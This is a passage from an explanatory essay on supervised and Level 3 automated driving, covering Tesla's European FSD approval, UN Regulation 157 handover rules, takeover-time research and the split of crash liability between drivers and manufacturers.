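Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany, which had also called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, agreed with Tesla on a limit of 10%. RDW approved the change on 3 November, along with a new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, drivers have to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier. At 55 km/h, the car can still avoid the pedestrian only if it reacts within about 0.35 seconds.

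None of these changes needed a better network. They make errors less harmful or drivers more likely to notice them. The name may matter as much as the speed if it affects how closely people watch. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the system is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the US.

### The American version

NHTSA had two investigations of FSD open in the spring of 2026, according to ETSC. One concerned traffic violations such as running red lights. The other, which NHTSA had recently escalated, concerned whether the system detects when glare or something else degrades its cameras and warns the driver in time. This directly affects supervision because a driver can't easily tell what the cameras no longer pick up.

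There have also been deaths. ETSC reports that Tesla settled a case over a 2023 crash in which a car in FSD mode struck a woman. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of a divided highway and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that its driver assistance was engaged. Such cases show that supervision can fail, but we can't tell how often without the distance driven and a fair comparison.

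The problem extends beyond Tesla. In March 2026, the NTSB found that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. It concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements" (quoted by ETSC).

RDW says that the American and European versions of FSD differ too much to compare. If so, US investigations and US safety statistics are equally weak evidence about the safety of the European version. US evidence about how well drivers monitor the system may still apply, because there is no obvious reason why Europeans would be better at it.

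### The vote on 15 December

The Dutch approval applied only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could recognise it, and about a dozen have. EU-wide approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee could vote on 15 December 2026.

France, previously one of the main critics, will vote in favour, its transport minister said on 4 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany is also in favour, and Italy has already recognised the approval. Together these three have a little under half of the EU's population, so Tesla still needs the support of many smaller countries. Jakobi reports that, according to a letter from the European Commission, everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary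 before approval. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

Traficom explains that approval would require the European Commission to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. The agency says this takes about two years, after which any company could use the technology. This already happened with the exemptions for BMW and Ford.

The case doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about error bounds. An authority approved an end-to-end network without proof about its error rate because a human was responsible. But the governments' main objections concerned speeding, driver monitoring and the system's name, and much of the dispute has been about the human whose responsibility was supposed to solve the problem.

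### What a supervised record can't show

Supervised driving produces a lot of data. At the rate of those first months, the Dutch fleet alone would cover about 130 million km a year on ordinary roads in all weather, far more than any test fleet would. Tesla can look for situations where drivers intervene and train the next version on them.

It is tempting to treat a good supervised record as evidence that the car could soon drive alone. But crashes reveal only the product of $e$ and $m$, and very different systems can have the same product:

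| System errors | Errors the driver misses | Crashes with a driver | Crashes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 km | 0.1% | 1 per 10 million km | 1 per 10,000 km |
| 1 per 100,000 km | 1% | 1 per 10 million km | 1 per 100,000 km |
| 1 per million km | 10% | 1 per 10 million km | 1 per million km |

All three fleets have the same crash record. Without drivers, the first would crash a hundred times as often as the third.

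A company that estimates $e$ directly by counting interventions will also count those made because the driver was nervous or wanted a different lane. Drivers also sometimes correct an error before anyone could tell how it would have ended. To find out which interventions prevented a crash, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next, so the estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is. The count also misses errors that happened to do no harm and that nobody noticed. Data from supervised cars are very useful for finding faults, but considerably less useful for showing that a car needs no supervisor.

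### Ten seconds alone

At Level 3, the driver has to respond only when the car issues a takeover request. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, sets the conditions for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. At first it allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

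A handover under the regulation goes roughly as follows:

1. The car recognises that it is approaching a limit, such as the end of the motorway or heavy rain, and issues a transition demand. It keeps driving.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning intensifies within four seconds.
3. If there is still no response after at least ten seconds, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².
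4. If a collision is imminent at any point, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre by itself.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while it stops. It has to handle whatever happens on its own for about 19 seconds, over more than half a kilometre. A severe technical failure may justify starting the stop sooner, but the car still has to complete it without help.

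Regulation 157 also defines the careful driver in numbers, while the newer UN rules do so only in words. Its guidance on vehicles that cut in models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge that the other vehicle is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could avoid a collision, it counts as preventable, and the system is expected to avoid it too.

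Suppose the car is doing 60 km/h and another cuts in at 40 km/h, so the gap is closing at 5.6 m/s. Counting the build-up of the brakes as half its length, the model driver needs

$$0.4 + 0.75 + \frac{0.6}{2} + \frac{5.6}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 1.8 \text{ s,}$$

or a gap of about 10 metres. A computer can react faster than this, so the standard isn't hard to meet once the system has detected the other car. Like the EU's cut-in formula, the model doesn't account for how often the system fails to detect it.

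### How quickly people return

Ten seconds is enough for most people to take over from an automated car, but not for everyone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest took almost 26 seconds.

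Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 takeover studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. Drivers were faster in more urgent situations and slower when using a hand-held device. But they may not regain normal control as soon as they take over. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer as steadily as usual.

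Nearly all these people were awake, sober and aware that they were in an experiment. Someone two hours into a real journey may be slower. This is why Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available, for instance from blinking and head movements, and to issue a takeover demand if it can't confirm this.

The formula for supervised driving needs a second term at Level 3:

$$\text{crash rate} = u + d \times n \times f$$

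Here $u$ is the rate of crashes for which the car never asks for help or asks too late, $d$ is how often it issues a demand, $n$ is the probability that the driver doesn't respond, and $f$ is the probability that the stop then ends in a crash. With one demand per 1,000 km, no response to 1% of them, and a crash in one stop in 1,000, the second term is one crash in 100 million km. (A fuller version would add drivers who take over and steer badly.)

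An unresponsive driver is therefore tolerable if stopping is safe. But the driver has no effect on $u$, which covers cases such as an undetected pedestrian or a stationary lorry that the network misclassifies as a bridge.

### Cars that came and went

Manufacturers have put Level 3 systems on sale, so regulators will approve them. Honda was first, leasing 100 cars in Japan in 2021. The main systems since then have had narrow limits:

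| Market | System | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | On sale from 2022; Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in 2026 |
| Germany | BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway traffic jams, up to 60 km/h | On sale from March 2024 |
| California and Nevada | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Certain freeways, up to 40 mph | Offered from 2023 |
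| China | Changan Deepal and BAIC Arcfox models | Certain roads, up to 50 and 80 km/h | First permits in December 2025, for company-run fleets and not private buyers |

The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported Mercedes' decision in January 2026 and attributed it to weak demand and high development costs. Mercedes shifted its focus to a supervised system that also works in cities. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had developed a Level 3 system for speeds up to 60 km/h but shelved it before launch for similar reasons.

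Buyers' hesitation is easy to understand. A Level 3 car needs extra sensors, duplicate brakes and steering, and a manufacturer willing to take responsibility for its driving. In return, the owner can read email in a traffic jam, but only on certain roads in decent weather. A supervised system costs less to build and works almost everywhere. Mercedes moved towards Level 2 even though it had approval for Level 3, so regulators' refusal to allow anything else can't be the only reason supervised systems appeal.

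### Who carries the risk

The case for supervision is strongest when a system's errors are frequent, slow and obvious. The driver corrects them, the manufacturer learns from them, and their frequency reminds the driver to keep watching. A regulator can also limit the damage by requiring lower speeds, stricter monitoring and monthly reports, as the Tesla case shows. If the alternative is to keep learned systems off the road until someone proves a bound for them, supervised use is a reasonable way to gain experience.

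But every improvement in the system weakens this case unless monitoring improves too. Legal responsibility doesn't keep $m$ low by itself. Drivers already have strong reasons not to crash, and the people in the Volvo experiment were motivated too. Responsibility does determine who pays after a crash. At Level 2, the driver is held responsible for a manoeuvre that the car selected, and the manufacturer bears less of the cost of a fault that it alone could have fixed.

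Level 3 moves that responsibility towards the manufacturer while the system is driving, which gives the company a reason to restrict the ODD to roads where it trusts the car. It also removes the excuse that someone should have been watching, because nobody is watching during the half-kilometre before a human has to respond.
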